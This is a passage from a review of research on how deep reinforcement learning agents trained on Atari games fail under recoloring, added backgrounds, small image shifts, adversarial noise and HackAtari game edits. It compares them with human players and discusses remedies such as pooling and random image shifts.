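| Boxing: red player, blue opponent | 96.8 → −2.5 | 83.6 → −9.2 | 96.3 → −2.4 | 98.6 → 96.2 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 177 → 277 | 379 → 345 | 290 → 306 | 360 → 347 |
| Breakout: redder paddle and ball | 177 → 14 | 379 → 13 | 290 → 52 | 360 → 349 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 12 | 34 → 22 | 32 → 23 | 33 → 33 |
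| River Raid: color set 2 | 8,987 → 221 | – | 7,849 → 393 | 8,077 → 8,179 |
| River Raid: color set 4 | 8,987 → 7,043 | – | 7,849 → 5,759 | 8,077 → 8,199 |

The conversion to gray may explain part of this pattern. In the original Boxing, the player is white and the opponent is black. Pure red has a gray value of 76 and pure blue has 29, so if the new colors were close to these, the recolored player looked more like the original opponent than the original player. The two River Raid color sets may also differ in how much they changed the gray values, though Blüml and colleagues do not analyze this.

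For the last column, a program found the objects on the screen, drew a white box in place of each one and made everything else black. Recoloring can't affect this input as long as the program still finds the objects, so the stable scores aren't evidence that PPO had learned a better policy. A milder version, which blacked out the background but kept the objects' own shades, is more informative. The agent using it scored 7,674 in River Raid with color set 2, close to its usual 7,939, which suggests that the ordinary agents had depended on the color of the river and its banks. In Freeway, where the cars changed color, its score fell from 33 to 22, no better than ordinary PPO.

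*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents trained with DQN or its variant QR-DQN lost nearly all their score in Breakout when the bricks were recolored, while agents trained with A2C or PPO lost almost nothing. Recoloring the score display and the wall above the bricks, a change of similar size, had no measurable effect on any of them. This pattern matches the saliency maps from the end of training, in which about 60% of the saliency on game objects fell on the bricks for DQN and QR-DQN, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO.

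The researchers suspected that DQN's replay memory was the cause, because it lets the network train many times on a rare event and on the pattern of bricks that happened to accompany it. They trained agents with memories of 100 to 1,000,000 steps. The bricks' share of saliency rose from about 25% with small memories to about 60% with large ones. Among DQN agents with similar scores, those with small memories tolerated the recoloring better. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each result is an average over only three agents.

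The choice of color may explain why DQN collapsed even though a DQN agent in the table above scored more when all the bricks were red. Red is already one of the wall's colors, and another color could change the gray picture more. The results for PPO agree better, since it coped with new brick colors in both studies. But it lost 82% of its score when the paddle and ball, which it has to follow, became redder.

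### Shapes added to the background

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg kept Breakout's objects unchanged and drew extra shapes behind them that had no effect on the ball. The A3C agent saw one 80-by-80-pixel grayscale frame at a time and had a recurrent memory instead of stacked frames. After 43 million frames of training, it scored 302 points in the ordinary game.

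| Shape added | Score | Score with translated images |
|---|---|---|
| A rectangle the size of a brick, in a fixed place | 3 | 362 |
| A square that moves between three places, every 1,000 steps | 0 | 300 |
| Green lines of different sizes | 2 | 300 |
| Diagonal lines on the left side | 0 | 338 |

A single extra rectangle was enough to ruin the agent's play. The green lines hid part of the ball in some frames, so they were not purely decorative.

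Fine-tuning, or further training on the changed game, took at least as long as training a new agent from scratch, and sometimes longer. Gamrian and Goldberg tried four versions of it. They updated the whole network, reset its output layers to random values, froze the layers that extract visual features, or froze those layers and reset all the others. They ran each version three times for 60 million frames, alongside new agents trained from scratch on the changed game. With the added rectangle, the new agents reliably passed 300 points, while the fine-tuned ones struggled to pass 200. Gamrian and Goldberg concluded that the original network had overfitted, meaning that it had learned incidental details of its training screens so thoroughly that they hindered later learning.

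Fine-tuning does not always fail this way. The Rainbow-IQN agent that Rusu and colleagues tested with a narrower paddle needed only 10 million more steps to overtake agents trained from scratch with that paddle. The two experiments differ in algorithm, length of training and type of change, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

#### Translating the picture back

As a remedy, Gamrian and Goldberg proposed changing the trained agent's input rather than the agent itself. Another network redraws each screen from the altered game in the style of the original game before the agent sees it.

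To train this translator, the researchers let an untrained agent play both versions and collected the screens, including 100,000 from the altered game. They had no matching pairs showing the same moment in both styles, so they used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One part, the generator, redraws altered screens in the old style. Another part, the discriminator, tries to tell the redrawn screens from real ones, and the generator improves by fooling it. On its own, this would allow the generator to draw any convincing Breakout screen, with the ball wherever it liked. Another generator therefore translates the result back, and training penalizes any difference between the start and end of the round trip:

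altered screen → old style → altered style ≈ altered screen

With translated images, the agent scored at least 300 points in all four games without any change to its own network. It still had the skill it needed but could not apply it to the altered images without translation. The scores also show that the added shapes had not made Breakout much harder.

The generator made errors when translating frames. It added, removed or smudged bricks and sometimes lost the ball. The published scores also slightly overstate the method's performance, because the researchers tested the agent with the translator at many points during the translator's training and kept the version that scored best. This selection uses scores from the altered game and takes more play than the 100,000 frames they count for Breakout. Scores also depended on the type of GAN. The scores in the table come from UNIT. An alternative,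 CycleGAN, scored between 253 and 360 points in three of the games but only 26 with the rectangle.

Gamrian and Goldberg then tried a harder case, the Nintendo driving game Road Fighter, where later levels have different scenery, narrower roads and sharper turns. An A2C agent that scored over 10,000 points on the first level scored zero on the other three. Translation raised its scores to 5,350, 5,350 and 2,050. The generator sometimes left out cars and often painted cars of other colors red, so the agent avoided bonus cars worth 1,000 points each. A new agent given five of these flawed games per level as demonstrations passed 10,000 points on every level after 13 to 39 million frames, compared with 54 to 159 million when trained from scratch.

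### Video behind the game

*Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Pineau, 2018) used a stronger distraction than a fixed rectangle. It replaced the black pixels of 16 Atari games with videos of traffic on real roads, then tested PPO, A2C, DQN and ACKTR, an actor-critic method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

The agents trained with videos in the background, and the training and test backgrounds came from the same 840 videos. The results therefore do not show how an agent trained on black backgrounds would react to traffic videos without further training.

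Zhang and colleagues' learning curves show that with video backgrounds, the agents failed completely in some games and lost only a little in others. In four games, they also tried a background of random noise that changed on every frame, to check whether any unpredictable background would lower scores as much. Scores were highest on black, lower with noise and lowest with video, but the gap varied a lot between games. In Amidar, PPO and ACKTR played almost as well with noise as on black but did very badly with video, while in Beam Rider every algorithm failed with either. Video is probably worse because it contains coherent moving shapes that resemble game objects, and the agent can't use color to tell them apart in a gray picture.

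Zhang and colleagues suggest that in the games where video did little harm, the agents may have been playing open-loop, that is, without responding to what was on the screen. Their good evidence for this comes from simulated walking and swimming robots, where PPO and A2C learned equally good policies when random noise replaced the entire picture. They did not repeat that test in Atari, although Hausknecht and colleagues had shown in 2014, using evolved networks fed with noise, that some Atari games can be played open-loop.

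The experiment is less useful for ranking the algorithms, because Zhang and colleagues found large differences in performance between two published implementations of them.

### Blur, brightness and tilted pictures

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested changes that affect the whole picture at once. The agents had trained with Double DQN on normal screens. The measure is the share of the possible loss that a change caused:

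impact = (normal score − score with the change) / (normal score − lowest possible score)

An impact of 100% means that the agent did as badly as the game allows. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Change | Bank Heist | James Bond | Pong | River Raid | Time Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| Blur | 98% | 64% | 100% | 95% | 59% |
| Rotation | 100% | 64% | 99% | 94% | 58% |
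| Shift | 99% | 87% | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| Compression | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 58% |
| Change of perspective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% | 62% |

Some of these changes were very small. A rotation of 1.4 degrees left the Bank Heist agent with 2 points. In James Bond, moving the picture by one pixel lowered the agent's score by 87%. In Pong, shifting the picture two pixels along one axis and one along the other made the agent lose every point. The shift moved the paddle, ball and walls together, so the game was the same but appeared in a slightly different part of the agent's view.

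Other changes were larger than Korkmaz's description of them as imperceptible suggests. The brightness and contrast setting for River Raid multiplied each pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. If the values ran from 0 to 255, everything darker than about 115 turned black. Korkmaz judged visibility by comparing how image-recognition networks respond to the original and altered images, and did not ask people to look at them. The strength of each change also varied from game to game, with rotations of up to 5 degrees, so the columns can't be compared with one another.

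### Changes designed to cause failure

Adversarial noise differs from these changes because an attacker calculates it to make a network fail. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked DQN, A3C and TRPO (a forerunner of PPO) in four Atari games. For each picture, they used the agent's own network to work out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make its preferred action less likely, then changed every pixel slightly in that direction. In many cases a change of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, cut the score by half or more. When the attack could instead change a few pixels by a large amount, the most harmful change in one Pong scene was to add a fake ball below the real one. Noise calculated from a different agent's network also worked, though less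 well. Random noise has to be far stronger to do similar damage, and in Pong, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found calculated noise to be orders of magnitude more effective. A successful attack therefore proves that a harmful change exists close to the normal picture, but not how likely the agent is to meet one by accident.

Korkmaz's results suggest that harmful changes are not so rare. In all five games, at least one ordinary change did more damage than the adversarial noise it was compared with. The noise had an impact of 45% in James Bond and 57% to 100% in the other four games. None of the ordinary changes required access to the agent's network, although Korkmaz chose their strength for each game.

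#### Agents trained to resist the noise

Korkmaz tested two training methods meant to protect agents against such attacks. SA-DDQN adds a penalty during training if a small change to the pixels could make a different action look best. RADIAL calculates the range of values each action could have under such a change, and penalizes overlap between the preferred action's range and those of the other actions.

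Over a wide range of settings, agents trained with these methods were more sensitive to changes in brightness, contrast, rotation and compression than ordinary agents were. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness made their performance collapse but hardly affected the ordinary agent. Korkmaz reported the same pattern for SA-DDQN in an earlier workshop paper, *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies*.

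A direct comparison is less clear at the stronger settings in the table above. In Bank Heist and Pong, nearly every change had an impact of more than 95% on all three kinds of agent, which leaves little room for one to do worse than another. The main exception is blur in Bank Heist, which had an impact of 98% on the ordinary agent but only 0.3% on the protected agent trained with SA-DDQN. In Pong, both protected agents also withstood blur slightly better than the ordinary one.

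Korkmaz attributes the added sensitivity to the kind of detail each change affects. Adversarial noise adds fine speckle to a picture, while a change in brightness affects broad areas, so training that focuses on speckle may leave an agent more vulnerable to broad changes. This explanation fits the results for brightness and blur. It fits rotation and compression less well, because Korkmaz classes both as changes to fine detail, yet the protected agents were more sensitive to them too.

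## Do agents fail on easier versions of their games, and do people?

An agent may score lower after a change only because the game became harder, as with the narrower paddle in Breakout. Added difficulty can't explain a collapse in score when the change makes the game easier. Such a collapse suggests that the agent had learned something other than the task, since a person who can cross a busy road can also cross an empty one.

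A change that makes a game easier for a person, who already knows the aim, may not make it easier for an agent. It can remove the only source of points the agent had found, or produce screens the agent never saw in training. Failure on unfamiliar screens shows that the agent generalizes poorly, but not which cue it had relied on. Pong is the clearest case because researchers identified the cue before removing it.

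### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that Pong agents had learned to follow the other player's paddle instead of the ball. They noticed this in an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of objects, calculates quantities such as the distance between two of them, and chooses its move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. In one position, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

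This works because Pong's computer opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions on every tenth frame, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's therefore also keeps it roughly level with the ball. The ball also flickers, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable cue.

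To test the idea, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Scores fell to about the level of random play for both the readable agent and an ordinary PPO agent that saw the screen. DQN agents did similarly badly.

A screen without an opponent is unfamiliar, so this collapse alone doesn't prove that the agents had used the opponent to find the ball. It also doesn't show whether anyone could play well without seeing the opponent. To test this, the researchers retrained the readable agent with the opponent removed from its list of objects. It averaged 17.5 points in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for the version with the full list, and it could also play when the opponent was invisible. It won by hitting steep shots that the opponent has trouble catching. The opponent's position was therefore unnecessary, and you couldn't tell from the scores in the ordinary game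 which cue an agent was using.

### How to make a lazy enemy

Another test keeps the opponent visible but breaks the link between its height and the ball's. It uses HackAtari, the tool that also supplied the recolored games described earlier, which overwrites the console's memory while a game runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced the tool with 50 variations on 16 games. One simple edit turns the cars in Freeway black by setting memory cells 77 to 86, which store their colors, to zero. Some edits, such as switching to another maze, are made once at the start of an episode. Others have to be repeated at every step because the game keeps writing its own values back.

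In the "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Pong holds the opponent's position in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 50 achieves nothing, because the game ignores the new value and replaces it at the next step. Cell 21 does control the paddle, so the program works as follows:

1. Compare the ball's position with its position one step earlier to find out which way it is moving.
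2. If it is moving toward the agent, write into cell 21 the height the opponent had when it hit the ball.
3. If it is moving toward the opponent, leave the cell alone, so that the opponent chases the ball as usual.

The opponent is therefore frozen while the agent has to position its own paddle. If the opponent hits the ball near the top of the screen and the ball travels to the bottom, the opponent's paddle would follow it down in ordinary Pong but stays at the top in the lazy version. An agent that copies the opponent's position will wait at the top and miss. The opponent should be no harder to beat, since it starts moving only after the agent has returned the ball.

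PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 points in that game but −12.6 against the lazy enemy, equivalent to losing 21 to about 8. Random play scored −20.1, so the agents had kept some ability to return the ball. PPO agents trained against the lazy enemy averaged 18.1, so the changed game was not too hard for PPO.

### Why attention maps did not reveal the cue

The researchers also made attention maps (also known as saliency maps) of the Pong agents. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect for a good player, who watches the ball to return it and the opponent to aim past it.

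But an agent that copies the opponent's height also needs to see the opponent. A map shows how strongly an object influences the decision but not how the network uses it, so aiming past the opponent and copying its height can produce similar maps. The decision tree was more informative because each of its tests shows which quantity is used, such as the distance between the paddles, and the value at which the decision changes.

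*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists further problems with how researchers use these maps. They typically inspect a few frames from one trained agent and describe the strategy they think they see, which invites confirmation bias. Maps also respond to an object's size, color and edges, and different methods of making them can disagree. The paper cites Atrey and colleagues, who found that researchers had tested only 7% of such interpretations by experiment.

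It also describes earlier work in which the attention of PPO agents became more like human gaze as their scores improved during training. Such a resemblance is weak evidence of a shared strategy, since in Pong people also look at the ball and both paddles. The paper itself adds up the saliency on each object, follows the totals through training, and compares them with the agent's behavior when something changes, as in the recolored Breakout games described earlier. The paper acknowledges that the totals alone cannot establish whether a policy uses an object.

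### Nine changed games, played by PPO and by people

The 2024 HackAtari experiments also tested at least three people per game, who practiced the original and then played both versions. The PPO agents trained for 10 million frames, a twentieth of the usual amount. The table gives average scores.

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | PPO trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
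|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |
| Freeway: cars all at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway: cars all black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Frostbite: ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
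| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Pong: lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |

PPO scored lower in every changed game, while people scored higher in all but Boxing. In seven of the nine rows, agents trained on the changed game reached at least 90% of the original score, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders they far exceeded it. Extra difficulty therefore explains little of PPO's loss in those seven rows.

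Delfosse and colleagues explain that people could walk safely to the end of the level in the modified Donkey Kong and Kangaroo, but the PPO agents had never been rewarded for doing so. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys instead, because that earns more points than climbing, as the Pong researchers had found. Without monkeys, such an agent has nothing to punch and no habit of climbing. The safe version is easier for someone who knows where to go, but it was harder for PPO to learn. Agents trained on it also scored 0, presumably because random exploration almost never reached a reward.

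An agent that scores 0 in the safe version may therefore have learned exactly what the score rewarded, rather than relied on a misleading visual cue. The Pong researchers treated the Kangaroo problem as a badly designed reward and corrected it by giving their readable agent extra reward for moving toward the joey. That agent then completed the level.

In Pong, people averaged −12.2 against the lazy enemy, almost the same as the PPO agents that had supposedly failed. They had also played ordinary Pong badly, scoring −13.7, far below the human reference of 14.6 that researchers normally use. Their gain of 1.5 points is small compared with the differences between players. The result supports the claim that PPO lost its skill, but it doesn't show that people play well against the lazy enemy.

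In Freeway, the human average rose by 35% when the cars were black, even though a new color doesn't make the road itself easier to cross. The rise may reflect practice, since people who are still improving at a game will often score higher in whichever version they play last. With so few players, it could also be chance, or black cars may be easier to see. In Donkey Kong, all the players scored exactly 50,000 in the changed game, which suggests that they had reached a limit.

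### Stopped cars, shifted shields and IMPALA

In May 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extended the tests to 17 games and several algorithms, including IMPALA. The agents trained only on the original games, with a sticky-action probability of 0.25, so replaying a single memorized sequence could not explain their scores. The researchers summarized 30 episodes from each setting, over three training runs, with an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme games don't dominate.

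Most of the changes simplify a game, and others, such as new colors, should make no difference to a competent player. In Space Invaders, one edit moves the shields by one pixel and another by three, and neither gives a person a reason to play differently. Agents receive a shrunken picture, in which even the three-pixel move shifts the shields by only about one and a half columns.

Another edit stops all the cars in Freeway, so that the chicken can cross safely. According to the study's project page, agents failed even at this. The Freeway agent that Koul and colleagues analyzed in 2018 should have done well here, because it pressed Up at every step. An agent that fails must be responding to the cars in some way, for instance by waiting for them to move. The failure is also evidence that the agent hasn't learned the simple relation between a car's movement and the danger it poses.

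IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of 15 games, yet its average across the changed games stayed above the human reference. This can happen because some Atari agents start far above the reference. DQN's 401 points in Breakout gave it a human-normalized score of 13.3, where 1 equals the human reference, and halving its points would still leave it at about 6.6. An agent can therefore average above 1 despite large losses, and even while playing some games worse than a person. The reference also comes from the original games, so if a change lets people score more, an agent above the reference may still score less than people would in the new version.

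*JAXtari* describes the finding as failure on variants that become easier for humans. This is more careful than just calling the variants simpler, because they may not be easier for an agent that has learned to earn points in another way.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If color was misleading the agents, giving them a list of objects without colors should help them, much as the white boxes did in the recolored games. Many object-centric agents receive only each object's type, position and speed, so changing the rules or the layout tests what they have learned better than recoloring does.

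Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, tested object-centric agents on ten HackAtari variations, none of which was a simple recoloring. All the agents trained with PPO for 40 million frames on the original games, in five runs per game. Some received each object's position on the screen, while others received its position relative to a chosen object, usually the player's character. With relative positions, a car 10 pixels above the chicken gave the same input anywhere on the screen. The table gives three agents' scores before and after six of the changes. The two object-centric agents used the same simple network.

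| Game and change | Pixels | Objects, screen positions | Objects, relative positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: gravity | 205 → 185 | 131 → 155 | 193 → 213 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 0 | 32 → 32 |
| Frostbite: ice floes moved | 285 → 46 | 516 → 32 | 288 → 168 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a later level | 3,907 → 466 | 2,399 → 128 | 3,643 → 241 |
| Pong: opponent hidden | 17 → 17 | 18 → −19 | 18 → 18 |
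| Space Invaders: left shield removed | 735 → 622 | 367 → 384 | 488 → 335 |

When the object-centric agent was given screen positions, it never crossed the road once the cars had stopped, even though it had perfect information about where they were. A list of objects is evidently not enough to prevent shortcuts. When it was given relative positions instead, the agent crossed as often as before. Neither version coped with the later level of Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze walls are different.

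The variation in the Pong row hides the opponent by deleting it from the list of objects, so the agent that plays from pixels still sees it. Its unchanged score of 17 therefore doesn't contradict the 2024 experiment in which the opponent disappeared from the screen and pixel agents failed. The unchanged score with relative positions is more surprising, because the readable agent of 2024 also received distances between objects, along with their screen positions, and still came to depend on the opponent. Relative positions therefore don't always prevent this shortcut, and we can't tell from the Pong scores alone why they did here.

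To combine the games, Derstroff and colleagues calculated the share of performance that each agent retained:

retained share = (score after the change − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

In some games, the retained share depends heavily on the lowest possible score, which in Boxing is -100. With one arm, PPO's Boxing score dropped from 90.9 to 1.9, so it went from winning easily to roughly breaking even. The formula gives a retained share of 101.9 / 190.9, or 53%. Measured from random play in the original game, which scores about 0.1, the retained share would be only 2%.

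By the researchers' formula, object-centric agents given screen positions lost 62% with the simple network and 30% with a transformer, which compares the objects in a set with one another. Object-centric agents given relative positions lost 7% and 4%, respectively. The pixel agent also lost only 7%, which seems to contradict the large losses reported in 2025.

Much of the difference comes from which changes were tested and how the results were averaged. The pixel agent lost 84% of its score in Frostbite and 88% in Ms. Pac-Man, but no more than about 15% in any of the other eight games. An interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of the results, which would include most of those two collapses. A plain average of the share of its score the agent kept in each of the ten games gives a loss of about 18%. The changes also include a mild gravity effect in Breakout and a swap of starting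 positions in Boxing, and the Pong change did not affect what the pixel agent saw. The later result shows that many HackAtari changes do little harm to PPO, but it does not contradict the severe failures.

### How people did, and whether the comparison was fair

The 2025 study also included a larger group of people, who learned an original game and then played a modified version. Their scores rose in most of the games but fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The study's claim that people, unlike agents, cope with simplified games therefore holds for most of the games tested, but not all. In those two games, the fall in human scores also removes the main reason for calling the change a simplification, and agents may have scored lower partly because the game became harder.

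The paper's appendix reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, while the main text also mentions 134. The difference of six people is too small to change the overall pattern, but it could affect the average for a single game because the players were spread over many games.

A more important problem is that people could keep learning during the test, while the agents could not. A person who misses the first few balls against a lazy enemy can work out what has changed and adjust. The agent's weights are fixed, so it will respond to the same situation in the same way however often it fails. The human score therefore reflects both how well people apply an old skill to a new version at once and how quickly they learn the new version. A group that kept playing the original game for the same length of time would show how much of the improvement came from practice.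 Scores from the first minute of the changed game would be more comparable to the agents' zero-shot scores.

Letting the agents learn too would probably not have closed the gap. Ten minutes of play is 36,000 frames. The PPO agents that mastered the lazy enemy in 2024 had trained on it for 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play. They had started from scratch, and an agent that already played Pong might adapt faster, but Rusu and colleagues' Breakout agent also trained for millions more steps before it played well with a narrower paddle. People do seem to have a real advantage here, though part of it is that they learn faster, rather than that their first response carries over better.

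People also bring knowledge from outside the game. Before they have seen Freeway, they know that a parked car is less dangerous than a moving one. The agents learned only from the screen and the score, and their training never included a stationary car. The two groups therefore entered the test with very different experience, although this doesn't excuse an agent that stands still at an empty road.

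### When the changes take away what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on this outside knowledge. They built a game resembling Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and opens a door. The only instructions were to use the arrow keys and finish quickly. The researchers redrew the game in ways that hid familiar cues, without changing the layout, goal or shortest route. They recruited 120 people for each version, and nobody played more than one.

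| What the researchers changed | Average time in minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects became plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the third row, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain objects stood among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
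| All of these kinds of cue were hidden | 20 | 40 |

Replacing the objects with plain blocks more than doubled the time people took, because they no longer knew what the objects were for. Nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so with blocks. Players did even worse with decoys because they could no longer tell which parts of the screen were worth visiting.

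In the hardest version, people moved around almost at random and visited nine times as many positions as in the original. Many gave up, even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because those who quit were likely doing worst and nobody could play for more than 30 minutes. Many participants said they could finish only by memorizing the game, which is much like what some Atari agents do.

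The researchers also trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game with similar changes. They gave the agent extra reward for exploring because ordinary A3C did not come close to finishing the game. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised platforms did not significantly change how long the agent took to learn. It needed almost twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its network applies the same visual filters across the whole picture and so benefits when two ladders have the same texture. Dubey and colleagues concluded that people had slowed down because they could no longer use their prior knowledge, not because the pictures had become more complex. The evidence for this is indirect because the agent played a smaller game and its averages cover only successful runs.

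The agent learned each version from scratch and had no old skill to lose, so this result doesn't show that agents are more robust than people. HackAtari instead tests whether a policy learned in one version still works in another. If Dubey and colleagues had trained the agent on the original pictures and then replaced them with blocks, its performance might well have collapsed. Their human players were also new to the game, so the slower times show how much knowledge from everyday life and other video games helps a beginner. They are weak evidence of how an experienced player would cope with a sudden change.

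The experiment is relevant to which changes count as simplifications. Most HackAtari edits keep the cues that people rely on. Cars still look like cars when they stop, and the ball in Pong is still the thing to hit. Changes that hid those cues would make human scores much worse, even if the rules and the best possible score stayed the same.

Familiar cues can also mislead people. In another of Dubey and colleagues' games, a robot and a princess stood in a mostly empty space with hidden rewards. All 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

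## Why do small changes break agents, and what makes them sturdier?

An agent that has memorized a sequence of moves will fail when the game changes, but many of the agents described so far reacted to the screen and failed anyway. Three other explanations are possible. A network may learn separately for each part of the screen, so a skill learned in one place does not carry over to another. Training may never have varied what the tester later changed. Or two cues may have pointed to the same action throughout training, so the agent earned the same reward whichever one it followed. Each explanation suggests remedies, and how well they work is some evidence for or against it.

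### Weights tied to one part of the screen

DQN's network begins with three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to the edge of a paddle can respond to it anywhere. Because the filters move by steps of up to four pixels, the output grid is smaller than the input:

output width = (input width − filter width) / step + 1

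| Layer | Filter width | Step | Output grid | Channels | Patch of the picture behind each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 84 × 84 | 4 | 1 × 1 |
| First | 8 | 4 | 20 × 20 | 32 | 8 × 8 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 9 × 9 | 64 | 20 × 20 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 7 × 7 | 64 | 36 × 36 |

The network then flattens the last grid into a list of 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers and connects each of them to all 512 units in a dense layer. These connections have about 1.6 million weights, or 95% of the network's total. (The total is closer to 1.7 million than to the rounded 1.5 million that van Hasselt and colleagues give.) The dense layer no longer shares weights across positions. A feature in one cell of the grid has its own 512 weights, and training them doesn't change the weights for the same feature one cell higher.

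Suppose a paddle is one pixel thick in the shrunken picture and always sits on row 77, counting from 0 at the top. The bottom row of cells in the final grid covers picture rows 48 to 83, and the row of cells above it covers rows 40 to 75, so only the bottom cells respond to the paddle. If an experimenter raises the paddle by five pixels on the original screen, it moves up two rows in the shrunken picture, to row 75, where it is covered by up to seven more cells. Those cells supply 7 × 64 = 448 numbers to the dense layer through 229,376 weights. Training adjusted those weights for balls and walls but never for a paddle, so their effect on the agent's choice is unpredictable.

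The bottom cells change too. A move of two rows is half the first layer's step, so the filters line up with the paddle differently. Only a move of eight rows, or 20 pixels on the original screen, would produce the old pattern one cell higher.

This calculation shows how a small move can cause trouble, but not that one caused any particular failure. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) measured the sensitivity directly in *Impoola*. They trained the IMPALA network, which is deeper than DQN's but also flattens its output, with PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games with computer-generated levels. In one of these games, Bigfish, shifting the characters against a stationary background substantially changed the probabilities of the agent's actions.

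They became much smaller when the researchers replaced flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its average over the whole grid:

pooled value = sum of the channel's values in all H × W cells / (H × W)

In DQN's network, pooling would leave 64 numbers instead of 3,136. This would make the network less sensitive to where things are, which seems to be what a player most needs to know. Some of that information can survive pooling, because convolutional layers can pick up absolute positions from the borders of the picture, as Trumpp and colleagues note.

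On levels that the agents had not seen in training, the largest network with pooling scored 17% higher than the largest without it and had 35% fewer weights. The gain was greatest in games where the view does not follow the player. Breakout and Pong also have a fixed view, but the researchers did not test Atari games. Sokar and Castro (2025) found in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that pooling raised Rainbow's scores across 60 Atari games. Pooling also helped with DQN's original convolutional layers. These tests used the ordinary games, so they do not show whether pooling would help with a raised paddle.

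### Shifting the training pictures

Another remedy leaves the network unchanged and trains it on shifted pictures. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) add a four-pixel border to each 84 by 84 picture by repeating the pixels at its edge, then cut out a random 84 by 84 square. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction, which allows 9 × 9 = 81 positions. They do this each time they draw a picture from the replay memory for training, but not while the agent is playing.

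The method assumes that a shift f does not change the value of any action:

Q(s, a) = Q(f(s), a)

Some changes to a picture also change which action is correct. In a mirror image of Breakout, for example, the agent would have to move the opposite way. Kostrikov and colleagues compared several common transformations and chose shifts because they balanced simplicity and performance well.

Random shifts of up to four pixels would put the paddle in the example above anywhere between rows 73 and 81, so weights that had never processed a paddle would get some training on one. But the walls, bricks and ball would move with it, so the agent would still never see the paddle closer than usual to the bricks or have to reach the ball sooner. Random shifts are therefore a natural remedy when the whole picture moves by a pixel or two, as in Korkmaz's tests, but a less obvious one when a single object moves.

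The Atari results instead measure how quickly an agent learns. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets only 100,000 decisions of practice, just under two hours of play. Adding random shifts to an improved DQN greatly raised its median human-normalized score, moving it above those of several more complicated methods. Because the test used the ordinary games, this result is evidence that shifts help a network learn from little experience, not that they help it cope with a changed game.

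*Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trains the image-processing layers separately from the policy, reports that shifting the images helped in some Atari games and hurt in others. Performance in Gravitar suffered when every image was shifted. Shifting each image with a probability of only 0.1 reduced the damage and kept some of the benefit in other games.

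There is little reason to expect training on shifted pictures to protect an agent against new colors, because shifting a picture doesn't change its colors. Korkmaz's agents trained to withstand calculated noise but became more sensitive to changes in brightness, so training against one disturbance does not necessarily help with another.

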